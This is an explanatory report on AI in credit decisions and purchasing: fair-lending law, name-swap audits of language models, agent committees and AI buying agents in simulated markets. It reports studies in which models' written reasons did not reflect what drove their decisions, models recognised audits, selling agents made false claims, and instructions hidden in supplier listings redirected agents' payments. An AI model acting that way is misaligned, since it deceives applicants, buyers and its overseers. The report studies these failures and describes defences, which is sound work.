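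Human decisions can still be useful training data, as Liu found with the Chinese loan officers who were best at gathering soft information. But before training a model to copy past decisions, a lender should check whether those decisions predicted repayment and whether they disadvantaged some groups without good reason.

### What Earnest agreed to change

The settlement does not require a person to approve each loan. It requires Earnest to check its underwriters as well as its models.

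| Subject | What Earnest must do |
|---|---|
| College variables | Stop using the Cohort Default Rate and school rank in any model |
| Immigration status | End the automatic refusal and not recreate it in a model |
| Models and automatic refusal rules | Test them for unfair outcomes every year and after events such as a model update |
| Underwriters | Train them, document their decisions, review these yearly and control overrides |
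| Refusal notices | Use interpretable models and be able to check the reasons on every notice |

Earnest must also set up a team to oversee its algorithms, and it must let employees report concerns about bias without repercussions. For each application, it must keep the data used, the model's prediction, how the prediction affected the decision, the price offered and any later repayment record. With these records, an auditor can see where underwriters departed from the model and how the approved loans were repaid.

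The records matter because Earnest allegedly did not follow some of its own policies. One policy required written certification to the compliance officer that any new lending criterion met the company's fair lending rules. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, the officer never received such a certification.

### Giving the applicant the real reason

When a US lender refuses credit, it must send an adverse action notice that states its specific reasons or tells the applicant how to obtain them. Regulation B, as quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, a thread on a bankers' forum, requires these to be the principal reasons. The lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low. "Too many missed payments in the past year" could be specific enough if it is true.

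The CFPB said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) that lenders using AI may not choose reasons from its sample forms if those reasons do not fit the decision. The CFPB has since marked the circular as archived, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B.

Earnest's employees allegedly had to choose the reasons for a refusal from a drop-down menu that left out some of the model's education variables. If the real reason was missing, they picked another one. Earnest later used software to generate the reasons, but the software sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the model had refused the applicant, without being able to see how it had reached the decision.

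In a hypothetical case, a graduate applies to refinance her student loan and scores 68 points when the cut-off is 78. To find the main reason she fell short, the lender compares her points with the average for applicants who just passed.

| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 22 | 23 | 1 |
| Savings | 14 | 16 | 2 |
| Payment history | 28 | 26 | None |
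| College default rate | 4 | 15 | 11 |

The main reason for the refusal is her college's default rate, but the menu does not include it, so an employee selects "insufficient savings". She saves for a year and earns the maximum of 20 points for savings. This raises her score to 74, but the lender refuses her again. With an accurate notice, she could have tried a lender that ignores this variable, or had grounds for a complaint. The false reason also hides the variable from regulators who read the notices.

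In more complex models, the effect of one factor can depend on another, so factors do not have a fixed number of points. Suppose a model estimates that a typical approved applicant has a 90% chance of repaying. High debts alone would lower this to 86%, and a new job alone to 88%, but an applicant with both gets 74%. Her debts lower the estimate by 4 percentage points if the lender considers them first and by 14 if it considers the job first, for an average of 9. The average for her job is 7. The two averages add up to the full drop of 16 points, and her debts are the principal reason for it. Developers call these averages Shapley values.

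The answer can change if the lender compares her with a different typical applicant, so the lender should choose the comparison in advance and use it consistently. The calculation explains only the model's recommendation, so if the model recommends approval and an underwriter refuses, the notice has to give the underwriter's reason.

Adverse action notices would not have solved the Apple Card problem. Someone who accepts a card with a low limit has generally not been refused credit under Regulation B, so the bank does not owe her a notice.

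### Testing for disparate impact

A lender can start by comparing approval rates:

Approval ratio = approval rate for one group / approval rate for the comparison group

If a lender approves 49% of Black applicants and 70% of White applicants, the ratio of the two approval rates is 0.70. Many testers look more closely when the ratio falls below 0.80, a rule of thumb from US employment law. A low ratio does not prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in their ability to repay, and a low ratio can arise by chance in a small sample. For most loans other than mortgages, US lenders generally may not ask about race, so testers often estimate it from surnames and addresses, which adds error.

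Under the traditional legal test, the lender must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business need. Even if it does, the practice can be unlawful if another practice would meet the need about as well with less harm to the group. Developers look for such an alternative by removing or reweighting variables, retraining the model, and comparing its approval ratio and profit with those of the original. The invented results below cover 1,000 applicants from each group. As in the earlier examples, a good loan earns $1,500 and a bad one loses $3,000.

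| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Approval ratio | Loans that default | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: uses college default rate | 700 | 490 | 0.70 | 50 | $1,560,000 |
| B: leaves it out | 670 | 540 | 0.81 | 60 | $1,545,000 |
| C: also leaves out payment history | 620 | 590 | 0.95 | 130 | $1,230,000 |

Switching to Model B would reduce profit by only 1%, so the lender would struggle to justify keeping Model A. Model C would reduce profit by 21% and lead the lender to approve many more people who cannot repay, which can hurt those borrowers too. Cases between these two are harder because someone has to decide how much profit to give up for a fairer result.

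Testers also have to choose carefully which applicants to compare. If they compared only applicants whose colleges had the same default rate, they would remove the effect of the disputed variable, and Model A could look fair. New York's comparison of women and men with similar credit characteristics has the same limitation.

The lender should repeat the test on final decisions, because testing the model alone would miss the effect of reviewers' changes. If reviewers working with Model B turn down 40 Black applicants whom it recommended and change nothing else, the ratio falls from 0.81 to 0.75.

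### The law in late 2026

Regulation B long recognised disparate impact as a form of discrimination. In April 2026, the CFPB removed disparate impact from the regulation and stated that ECOA does not recognise such claims. The change took effect on 21 July. Lenders still may not discriminate intentionally, which includes using a neutral criterion as a deliberate proxy for a protected characteristic, according to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*. Under this reading, a lender that used college default rates would violate the act only if it used them to favour or disadvantage a protected group.

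The change had begun in 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Consumer groups, vendors sue CFPB over changes to fair lending enforcement* (2026). Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) states that the CFPB had stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement by spring 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of which opposed it, and adopted the rule as proposed.

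Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Two consumer groups and two firms that test lending models for bias filed the first in Washington in May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second in October, Rouzer announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The rule was still in force in early November, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026).

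The main legal dispute is over the text of ECOA. The CFPB argues that the act does not mention disparate impact or use the language about effects found in other statutes. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) agrees that the old approach often went beyond the act's wording. The plaintiffs in the first case reply that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, and that the Supreme Court relied on the same wording when it recognised disparate impact in employment law.

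The practical argument for disparate-impact liability is stronger for automated lending than for individual loan officers. A model has no intentions, and its developers may not know that a variable disadvantages a group until they test it. If the law prohibits only intentional discrimination, lenders have less reason to run that test. The two firms among the plaintiffs also have a commercial interest in this liability because they sell this kind of analysis.

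Lenders still have legal reasons to test for disparate impact. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises them not to abandon this analysis, because they can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under many state laws. Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Disparate Impact Lives*, treat the Earnest settlement as an example of state enforcement. The new rule weakens the part of that case that relied on ECOA, but the Attorney General also alleged that using college default rates was an unfair practice under Massachusetts consumer protection law.

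New Jersey has adopted its own disparate impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This objection would clearly apply to a lender that set a lower cut-off for one racial group. It is weaker against a lender that replaces Model A with Model B, because the new model applies the same criteria to everyone and does not use race. But the lender considered race when it compared the models, and courts may disagree about whether that is allowed.

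In May 2026, the CFPB dropped prices and reasons for refusal from the data it requires small-business lenders to report. Researchers and community groups will also find it harder, as a result, to check whether a lender charges similar firms different prices or refuses them for different reasons.

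## Language models that assess loan applicants

A lender can usually calculate which factor contributed most to a conventional credit model's refusal. This is harder with a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. A lender can paste in an application and get an approval or refusal with a fluent paragraph of reasons.

A conventional model uses only the fields its developers chose, such as income and missed payments. A language model can also read a business plan, a borrower's letter or a loan officer's notes, so it can use some information that is hard to express in numbers. But it typically predicts less well than a conventional model on tables of figures, according to *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft by Tripathy and Buckmann (2026). Some researchers therefore propose hybrids, in which a language model extracts facts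 from text and a conventional model uses them to estimate risk. If the language model is biased against some borrowers when it reads their letters, the final score can be biased too.

The form of the question can also affect the answer. Tripathy and Buckmann asked two versions of Google's Gemma 3 to answer "A" to approve a mortgage or "B" to refuse it. The version that hadn't been trained to follow instructions approved every application, whatever the credit score, probably because "A" is more common than "B" in its training text. The version that had been trained to follow instructions approved applicants with high scores more often than those with low scores.

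### Written reasons and real reasons

A language model writes the reasons for its assessment the same way it writes anything else, by predicting likely words. Those reasons may describe how a sensible underwriter would think rather than what affected the model's answer. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) cites earlier research in which models' reasons were often plausible but did not necessarily reflect how the models reached their answers.

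*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compares models' descriptions of how each factor affected their predictions with the effects measured by SHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values. On financial data that included loans, the two agreed only slightly more than half the time on average. If a factor can only raise or lower a prediction, random guesses would match SHAP almost as often. Asking the models for a rationale moderately improved agreement.

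Suppose a language model rejects a florist's loan application, citing her high debts. The lender deletes a sentence about her recent divorce and runs the application again, and this time the model approves it. Her debts have not changed, so the divorce affected the decision even though the model's stated reasons omitted it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a way to generate such tests automatically. A language model writes two versions of a loan application, one with a chosen concept clearly present and one with it clearly absent, keeping everything else as similar as possible.

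A reviewer who checked only the stated reason would confirm that the florist's debts were high. Wang and colleagues' evaluators caught errors by comparing an algorithm's reasons with the application, but this works less well if those reasons did not produce the recommendation. In the United States, a lender that copied such reasons into a refusal notice could also break its duty to give the real ones.

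### Two audits that changed the applicant's name

Researchers often test for discrimination with applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Some earlier audits found that language models favoured women and minorities, while others found that the models penalised them. Two audits from 2026 found almost no difference in decisions.

| | Tripathy and Buckmann | Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), *The Audit Decides the Verdict* |
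|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 3, with checks on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 | Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Decisions | Mortgages | Hiring, consumer credit and medical triage |
| Applications | 1,500 pairs, each with one typically Black and one typically White name | 12 profiles in each field, each shown under 40 names |
| Task | Approve or refuse | Rate from 1 to 5, approve or refuse, and rank four applicants |
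| Result | Gemma approved 27.27% of White-named and 27.13% of Black-named applicants | None of 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction |
| Internal representations | Examined | Not examined |

In the mortgage audit, Gemma approved only the White-named applicant in 12 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 10. Chance could easily produce that difference. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 also treated the two groups alike.

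Vohra and Ravikiran wanted to explain why earlier audits disagreed. A study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. If this pattern were general, whether a model looked biased could depend on the format of the question. The researchers made 40,726 requests and focused on 36 main comparisons, covering four demographic groups, three fields and three tasks. About two of these would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so the researchers applied a stricter standard, which none of the comparisons met.

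The lending audit provides stronger evidence on ratings than on rankings. Black-named applicants scored 0.045 points higher on the five-point scale, which was not significant after the correction. In the rankings, the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.13 places or more, so it could have missed a penalty the size of the largest gap in the charity study, 0.067 places.

The models may also behave differently when an audit is obvious. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models their own earlier requests, the models labelled 89% of transparent audits as fairness tests, and all of them when given a list of possible purposes. But with the list, they also gave that label to 74% of disguised comparisons that contained no demographic contrast, compared with 5% without it, so the list itself prompted many of these answers.

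In the transparent audits, the models always ranked otherwise identical applications equally, whether the applicants' names suggested different races or only a hobby differed. Such ties reveal little about bias, so the researchers relied on disguised rankings of stronger and weaker applications. Without the list, the models described these rankings as fairness tests only 2% of the time. They never described an application shown alone that way. Tripathy and Buckmann also showed one application at a time, so their result is probably not explained by models recognizing the test, although they used different models.

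The design of an audit can also create false findings. In one check on hiring, Black-named applicants seemed to lose about 0.4 rating points when the researchers reworded the question. They then found that those names had ended up on weaker applications, and the gap disappeared once both groups had applications of equal quality. Being listed first improved an applicant's ranking by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect the researchers measured. Order can also matter when AI agents choose suppliers.

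### What equal decisions can hide

Tripathy and Buckmann also examined Gemma's internal representations of applicants. The model passes text through 48 layers, and each layer represents it as a long list of numbers. At each layer, they subtracted the average representation of White-named applicants from that of Black-named applicants. The difference grew from almost zero to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last. Near its peak, it was only about 1% of the size of the whole representation.

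To find out whether this difference could affect decisions, they added a multiple of it to the representations of White-named applicants:

new representation = original representation + intensity × average difference

Pushing the middle layers at an intensity of 40 turned nearly all of the 32 tested approvals into refusals. Pushing in the opposite direction for Black-named applicants who had been refused changed few decisions. In Qwen2.5, the pushes instead affected decisions about Black-named applicants most. In Llama 3.1, they made the output incoherent, so the test shows little about that model.

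An intensity of 40 is 40 times the average difference that the names produce. The experiment therefore shows that information about race inside the model can change decisions, but not that it does so in ordinary use. As a control, the researchers tested differences between names from the same racial group, which flipped far fewer decisions. But those differences were smaller, so the same intensity probably meant a weaker intervention.

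*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, by Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), gives evidence closer to ordinary use, because the researchers changed the model's internal representation of gender only within its normal range. In tests on 1,000 German credit profiles, changing an applicant's stated gender altered Llama 3.1's rate of "bad" credit ratings by less than 1%, while changing the internal representation altered it by about 5%, to the disadvantage of men. When applications contained strong implicit gender cues, the bias in the outputs rose towards the estimate from the internal changes. Letters and officers' notes may contain many such cues, which an audit that changes only a name will miss.

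The two name audits are compatible. Vohra and Ravikiran provide better evidence about what recent models decide, while Tripathy and Buckmann show that equal decisions can be fragile. In the latter audit, instructions that never mentioned race could open approval gaps of about 2 to 28 percentage points between White-named and Black-named applicants. Cheap additional training could also make the model discriminate. A lender should therefore repeat its tests of final decisions whenever it changes the instructions or the model. Neither audit shows whether the models approved applicants who would repay, because the applicants were fictional.

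### Unequal treatment before the decision

A lender could also divide an assessment among several AI agents. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested such committees, first in hiring, then on 24,000 simulated credit applications. Agents acting as a credit analyst, a risk officer and a borrower advocate, all run by the same language model, assessed each application before an underwriting review. The researchers varied details about the applicant but kept income and the requested amount the same.

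| Comparison | Approvals | Earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff in the work history instead of no gap | 0.6 to 7.9 percentage points lower | Scores 0.32 to 0.41 lower, and investigation requests 0.2 to 14.3 points more frequent |
| Lower-tier instead of top-tier university | 0.4 to 1.6 points lower | Scores 0.04 to 0.05 lower |
| Minority instead of majority | Differences of up to 3.7 points, in both directions | Investigation requests 0.01 to 3.18 points more frequent |

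The ranges cover four simulations, and Zhao and colleagues did not test the differences for statistical significance. The agents only proposed investigations, and nobody carried them out. A lender may also have a good reason to ask about a layoff, which can affect future income, but asking more questions because an applicant belongs to a minority is much harder to justify.

Extra questions can harm applicants even if approval rates stay equal. An applicant who has to find three more documents waits longer and may give up, and a test that counts only completed decisions would leave out anyone who did.

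The structure of the committee can contribute to the difference between racial groups. In the hiring simulations, a single GPT agent requested investigations of White and Black British candidates at nearly the same rate. When a committee of agents used the same model, the rates were 30.5% for White candidates and 35.7% for Black candidates.

A general reminder to avoid bias did not reduce the researchers' combined measure of unfair treatment in hiring. Instructions aimed at the specific problems they had found reduced it by 72%, but the researchers did not test these instructions in lending. A lender that uses several agents should log each agent's scores and requests and compare them between groups of applicants, because a reviewer who sees only the committee's recommendation cannot tell whether one agent asked some applicants for more evidence than others.

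### A design that keeps the language model out of the score

Lenders can limit these problems by having a conventional model estimate the risk and using a language model only to gather evidence. Tiwari (2026) does this in *CredWise*, a research prototype. Its credit model uses XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to estimate each applicant's chance of default. It predicts default for any applicant whose estimated chance is at least 23%.

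The agent layer directs questions to the right tool, finds relevant passages in the lending policy, and retrieves figures from approved database tables. It cannot change the database or the credit model's estimate. The reviewer then sees:

- the estimated chance of default and a risk level;
- the factors that raised or lowered the estimate, calculated with SHAP;
- relevant passages from the lending policy; and
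- figures for comparison from the loan database, with a summary.

The reviewer makes the final decision. Because SHAP calculates the factors from the credit model, the reviewer does not have to rely on a language model's account of its own reasoning. The language model could still misstate this evidence in its summary, but the reviewer can check the summary against the original figures and policy text.

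Tiwari trained the credit model on LendingClub loans from 2007 to 2016 and tested it on 56,311 loans from 2018. The model predicted that 22,091 of these would default, but only 5,749 did and the other 16,342 were repaid. It missed 3,118 defaults. Refusing every applicant the model predicted would default would turn away nearly three good borrowers for every bad one, so a human reviewer would have many errors to correct.

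The estimated probabilities were only slightly more accurate than giving every borrower the average default rate of 15.75%. Their Brier score, which is the average squared gap between estimate and outcome, was 0.1273, compared with about 0.1327 for the average rate (lower is better). The most influential factor was the loan's interest rate, which presumably already reflected LendingClub's assessment of the risk. A lender that has not yet set a rate would lack this information.

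The other parts did well in small tests. The agent layer directed 43 of 45 requests correctly, the best search method put the right policy section first for 26 of 28 questions, and all six database queries returned the expected results. But Tiwari checked the complete output for only one applicant, did not fully assess its fairness, and did not test whether it helped reviewers make better decisions. CredWise shows how to keep sources of evidence separate, but does not show that doing so improves lending.

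### When AI drafts the credit memorandum

In corporate lending, a banker usually recommends a loan in a credit memorandum, which a committee reads before it decides. AI tools can now summarise the borrower's accounts and draft much of this document. The Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) describes how such a tool can gradually become part of the decision. A bank buys it to enter financial statements into a standard format. Later the bank uses it to flag borrowers who are close to breaking a loan condition, then to draft parts of the memorandum, and eventually the bank's risk ratings start to follow its output. Nobody decided that the tool should help judge borrowers, so nobody updated the credit policy or checked the tool for that purpose.

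According to The Legal 500, a good memorandum explains why the loan makes sense, which risks matter most, what reduces them, and why the terms suit this borrower. An accurate summary that gives every fact the same weight does not show that anyone made these judgements.

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer wants to borrow $5 million. The AI draft lists a 12% fall in sales, a rise in debt and a stable industry outlook. The banker adds that the company lost one large customer, that she has read the contract with the replacement customer, and that deliveries to it start in July. She recommends lending $4 million until deliveries start and asks for monthly sales figures. A reader can see which risk she thought mattered and how it changed the terms.

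A language model could write a similar passage without anyone having read the contract. The writing alone therefore cannot prove that a person judged the borrower. The file should also contain evidence that a later reader can check:

- the AI draft and the final memorandum, with the name of the person who made each important change;
- the documents the tool read, any it could not read, and the assumptions it made;
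- dated notes of calls, visits and questions to the borrower; and
- each point on which the banker overrode the tool, with the reason.

The file also has to cover what happens after the loan is made. If a tool warns in March that the manufacturer is running short of cash and the company defaults in September, the bank has a dated record of the warning. According to the Legal 500, such an alert does not automatically count as knowledge in the legal sense, but it can become evidence in a dispute. The bank should record who read the alert, what that person decided and why, even if the decision was to do nothing.

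## AI buying agents in simulated markets

The order of options can matter far more when AI agents buy things than it did when language models ranked loan applicants, where the applicant at the top of the list had a slight advantage. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulated market at Microsoft, where agents chose suppliers and paid them without a person approving each purchase. Later experiments found that praise in a listing can also sway agents, and that some models concede much more than others when they bargain.

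### How the simulated market works

Each customer has a buying agent and each business has a selling agent. A customer might want a plate of flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The purchase takes four steps:

1. The buying agent searches and receives the names and short descriptions of some businesses.
2. It messages the ones it chooses to ask about prices and amenities.
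3. A selling agent answers and can send a proposal with items, quantities and prices.
4. The buying agent accepts a proposal by paying for it.

The businesses are invented Mexican restaurants and contractors, and the larger version of the market has 300 of them for 100 customers. The researchers calculate what each customer gains from a purchase:

Gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Value is twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, a customer who pays $12 at a suitable restaurant gains $10. A customer who requires outdoor seating but pays $9 at a restaurant without it loses $9.

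Bansal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open models. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. With an ordinary text search, giving agents 100 results instead of three cut customers' total gain by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% for Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

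### The first offer usually wins

To separate position bias from differences in quality, the researchers created three identical businesses and changed only their positions in the search results. An unbiased agent would choose each a third of the time. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to that, but the small model Qwen3-4B chose the third-listed restaurant 57% of the time and the third-listed contractor 67%.

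The order in which proposals arrived mattered much more. Agents accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions, while GPT-4.1, the least affected, accepted the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third's 13%. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents take the first acceptable offer without really comparing. If so, suppliers would gain more from answering quickly than from improving their price or quality.

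Taking the first of several equally good offers costs the buyer nothing, so the loss depends on how much the offers differ. Suppose all quotes are suitable and their prices are spread evenly between a low price a and a high price b. On average:

First quote = (a + b) / 2

Cheapest of n quotes = a + (b − a) / (n + 1)

If prices are spread evenly between $4,000 and $6,000, the first quote will average $5,000, the cheapest of three will average $4,500, and the cheapest of five will average about $4,333. A rule that requires at least three quotes can therefore save a lot, though each further quote saves less. But the rule cannot stop an agent from collecting three quotes and still paying the first supplier that answered, or from asking three expensive suppliers.

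A fixed waiting time deals with speed more directly. The agent cannot accept any quote before a deadline, and then it sees all the quotes together. This does not help a good supplier that the agent never contacted, or one that needs more time to prepare a quote than the deadline allows. The agent still has to read the quotes in some order.

Nobody appears to have repeated the first-proposal test on 2026 models. The closest newer tests examine how the order of a list affects choices. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between New York hotels and showed each choice in two orders. Five small models chose the first-listed hotel at least 88% of the time, regardless of what the hotels offered. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to the hotels' features. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shopping agents, also reports a strong bias towards the first option.

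Stronger models can choose by list order when the descriptions do not help them. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol choose among ten real data tools by their descriptions. Selling agents, told only to get their tools chosen more often, rewrote the descriptions every round. In most of these markets, the buying agents took the first-listed tool 8% to 25% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. But selling agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed features their tools lacked and copied one another until the descriptions were nearly alike. The buying agents then took the first-listed tool 61% to 79% of the time. On questions about Amazon products, the share of choices that would have produced an answer fell from almost 90% to about 30%, close to the result of random choice.

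The researchers shuffled the list for every question. Shuffling stops one supplier from benefiting every time, but if the agent picks whatever comes first, the purchase is random.

Randomising the order of items also doesn't remove an agent's preferences for particular names. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, compared items in the same list position and found that all 12 models they tested favoured some websites over others. They then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose only one of the two. At the median, the agent chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favoured website and the better one came from a disfavoured website, and 2% of the time when the websites were reversed. Hiding the website's name weakened the preference, so a purchasing department could hide suppliers' names while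 the agent scores their quotes. It would then have to assess each supplier's reliability separately.

*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) suggests filtering out unsuitable tools and then choosing at random among the rest. This is fair to equivalent suppliers. But if the remaining quotes differ in price, the buyer should compare them and choose at random only to break ties.

### Praise in a listing

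In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) studied how agents choose software tools from a registry, a directory in which providers describe their own tools. The results may not fully apply to goods such as gloves, but purchasing agents also read descriptions written by sellers.

In the main study, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini each chose between two tools that did the same job. Wang added four kinds of praise to one tool's description, none containing a checkable fact: superlatives, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", and claims about popularity, expert approval and delighted users. Together, they raised that tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A checkable detail, such as the forecast's resolution, had only about as much effect as a single superlative.

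Praise also led the agents to choose tools that could not do the job. They never chose one that covered the wrong region or language, but they sometimes chose one that failed a numeric requirement. For example, one task required an email to 120 people, and the praised tool could send to only three. Across four tasks of this kind, praise raised the share of runs in which nano chose the inadequate tool from 16% to 51%. For mini, tested on two of these tasks, the share rose from 0% to 21%. Wang separated out the numeric tasks only after seeing the data, and describes the main results as provisional until independent raters have checked the praise.

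In an earlier exploratory test, Wang warned the agents in their instructions that some tools were commercial partners. The warning clearly helped only one of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose the heavily advertised tool 12 points less often.

Changing what the agent reads worked better. When Wang put the tools' limits into separate fields, nano chose the adequate tool in 75% of the numeric tasks, up from 49%. When Wang also removed the sales text, it did so in 88%. A purchasing department could similarly have its agent score only the price, delivery date, quantity and certified quality.

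Scoring on fields cannot catch a false entry, so someone has to verify the entries. Tang and colleagues suggest that a platform show its own records of what each tool returned. A buyer of physical goods could use test certificates and past delivery records, although a new supplier has no delivery record. The scores also leave out any quality that has no field.

### Supplier text that carries instructions

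A supplier's text can also contain instructions aimed at the buying agent, like the hidden advice that led to forty overpriced orders in the first section. When Bansal and colleagues put such instructions into business descriptions, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B often sent all payments to the manipulating business, while Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added instructions or hype to slightly worse options and tested agents on several models, including Gemini 3 Pro. The agents often chose these options even though they could identify the better one.

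A buying system can guard against hidden instructions in supplier text by treating the text as data. One program copies the price, quantity and delivery date from each quote into fixed fields, and the agent that chooses and pays receives only those fields. If the copying program is a language model, a hidden instruction could still make it enter a wrong price, so ordinary software should compare the entries with the original quote. These steps cannot detect a false delivery date that a supplier states in the normal place.

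### Models that bargain differently

An agent that resists manipulation can still negotiate badly. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer had private information about demand for the product, and the two sides bargained over a quantity and a total payment. The table shows the buyer's share of the gains when the same model ran both sides.

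| Model family | Average buyer's share | Range within the family |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | 40% | 38–42% |
| Google's Gemini | 50% | 44–54% |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 70% | 53–91% |

If a contract creates $100,000 in gains, the buyer gets $40,000 on average when both sides use GPT and $70,000 when both use Qwen. But a firm usually cannot choose the other side's model, and the Qwen buyers probably did well partly because the Qwen sellers conceded so much. When the leading models from different families negotiated with each other, Gemini captured 67% of the gains as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Qwen captured only 27% as a seller.

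A firm's choice of model is a commercial decision, because it can shift profit to the other side even when the agent completes every deal. The people responsible for prices and margins should help make that decision and should approve the agent's instructions. In the experiment, instructions about how patient to be accounted for 90% of the variation that the design produced in how gains were divided.

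The choice of model matters even without bargaining. In Kireyev's hotel test, GPT-5.4 chose rooms averaging $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini, given the same choices, averaged $393. Phi-4 Mini gave more weight to quality, so the extra money was not necessarily wasted, but an employer might not have wanted to spend it.

In 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest group of models in the bargaining study also accepted contracts that lost money for one side. The middle group did so in 0.6% and the strongest group never did. Software can block such contracts by recalculating the expected profit, but this check cannot catch a profitable contract in which the agent gave away far more than necessary. A firm could look for such concessions by running the same negotiation with several models and comparing the terms, and could repeat the test when a model changes.

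### Why the winning bid is not enough

Suppose a factory's agent recommends buying gloves from Supplier A for $5,200. Supplier A exists, the gloves meet the specification, and the price is below the $6,000 cap. A manager who sees only this bid has no reason to refuse it, but any of the following could have happened.

| What happened | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The agent chose A before B's quote of $4,600 arrived | All quotes, with their arrival times |
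| The agent chose A because it came first in the list | The same quotes in a different order |
| A's sales text outweighed C's lower price | The same quotes without the sales text |
| A's catalogue told the agent to ignore D | The full text that the agent read |
| A would have accepted $4,800 | The negotiation record and recent market prices |

The manager's chance of correcting the error (d in the earlier test of when a review is worthwhile) is close to zero. Segregation of duties does not solve this if the person who releases the payment sees the same bid.

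People can miss such losses even when their own property is at stake. In an Anthropic experiment, AI agents traded employees' belongings, and the employees returned only to hand over the items. Stronger models got better deals, and the people who got worse deals did not notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*.

A purchasing department can test whether the order of quotes biases its buying agent by replaying past purchases. In a hypothetical example, it replays 200 purchases with the quotes in reverse order, and the agent changes its choice in 50. Some of these changes may be random, so the department also replays the purchases with the quotes in their original order, and the choice changes in 10. The order of quotes therefore probably affected about 40 of the 200 choices. The department can repeat the test with suppliers' names hidden or their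 sales text removed, but it cannot replay quotes from suppliers the agent never contacted.

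## Two AI purchasers at work: Walmart's negotiator and Anthropic's shop

A purchasing department can also prevent some bad purchases by giving its agent less to decide. The retailer Walmart limited its negotiating software to agreeing a few contract terms with existing suppliers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, gave an agent the broader job of running a small shop at a profit, which meant finding suppliers, ordering stock and setting prices. Walmart reported savings from the start, while Anthropic's shop lost money at first and later mostly made a profit.

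### What Walmart let the software negotiate

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about a fifth had signed standard contracts, often without negotiation. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022), which a Walmart executive co-wrote, explains that hiring more buyers to negotiate with these suppliers would have cost more than it gained. If a supplier sells Walmart $20,000 of equipment a year, a 1.5% saving is worth $300, and a day of a buyer's calls and emails could cost that much.

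Walmart licensed a chatbot from Pactum, an AI provider, in 2019 and began a three-month pilot in Canada in January 2021. It invited about 100 small suppliers, and 89 took part. Walmart focused on pre-approved suppliers of things its stores use, such as carts and fleet services, rather than goods they sell. Its buyers picked firms for which they had accurate payment data and saw clear room for better terms.

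| What Walmart wanted | What the software could offer in return |
|---|---|
| A discount for early payment, or more time to pay | 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before Walmart ended the contract, instead of none |
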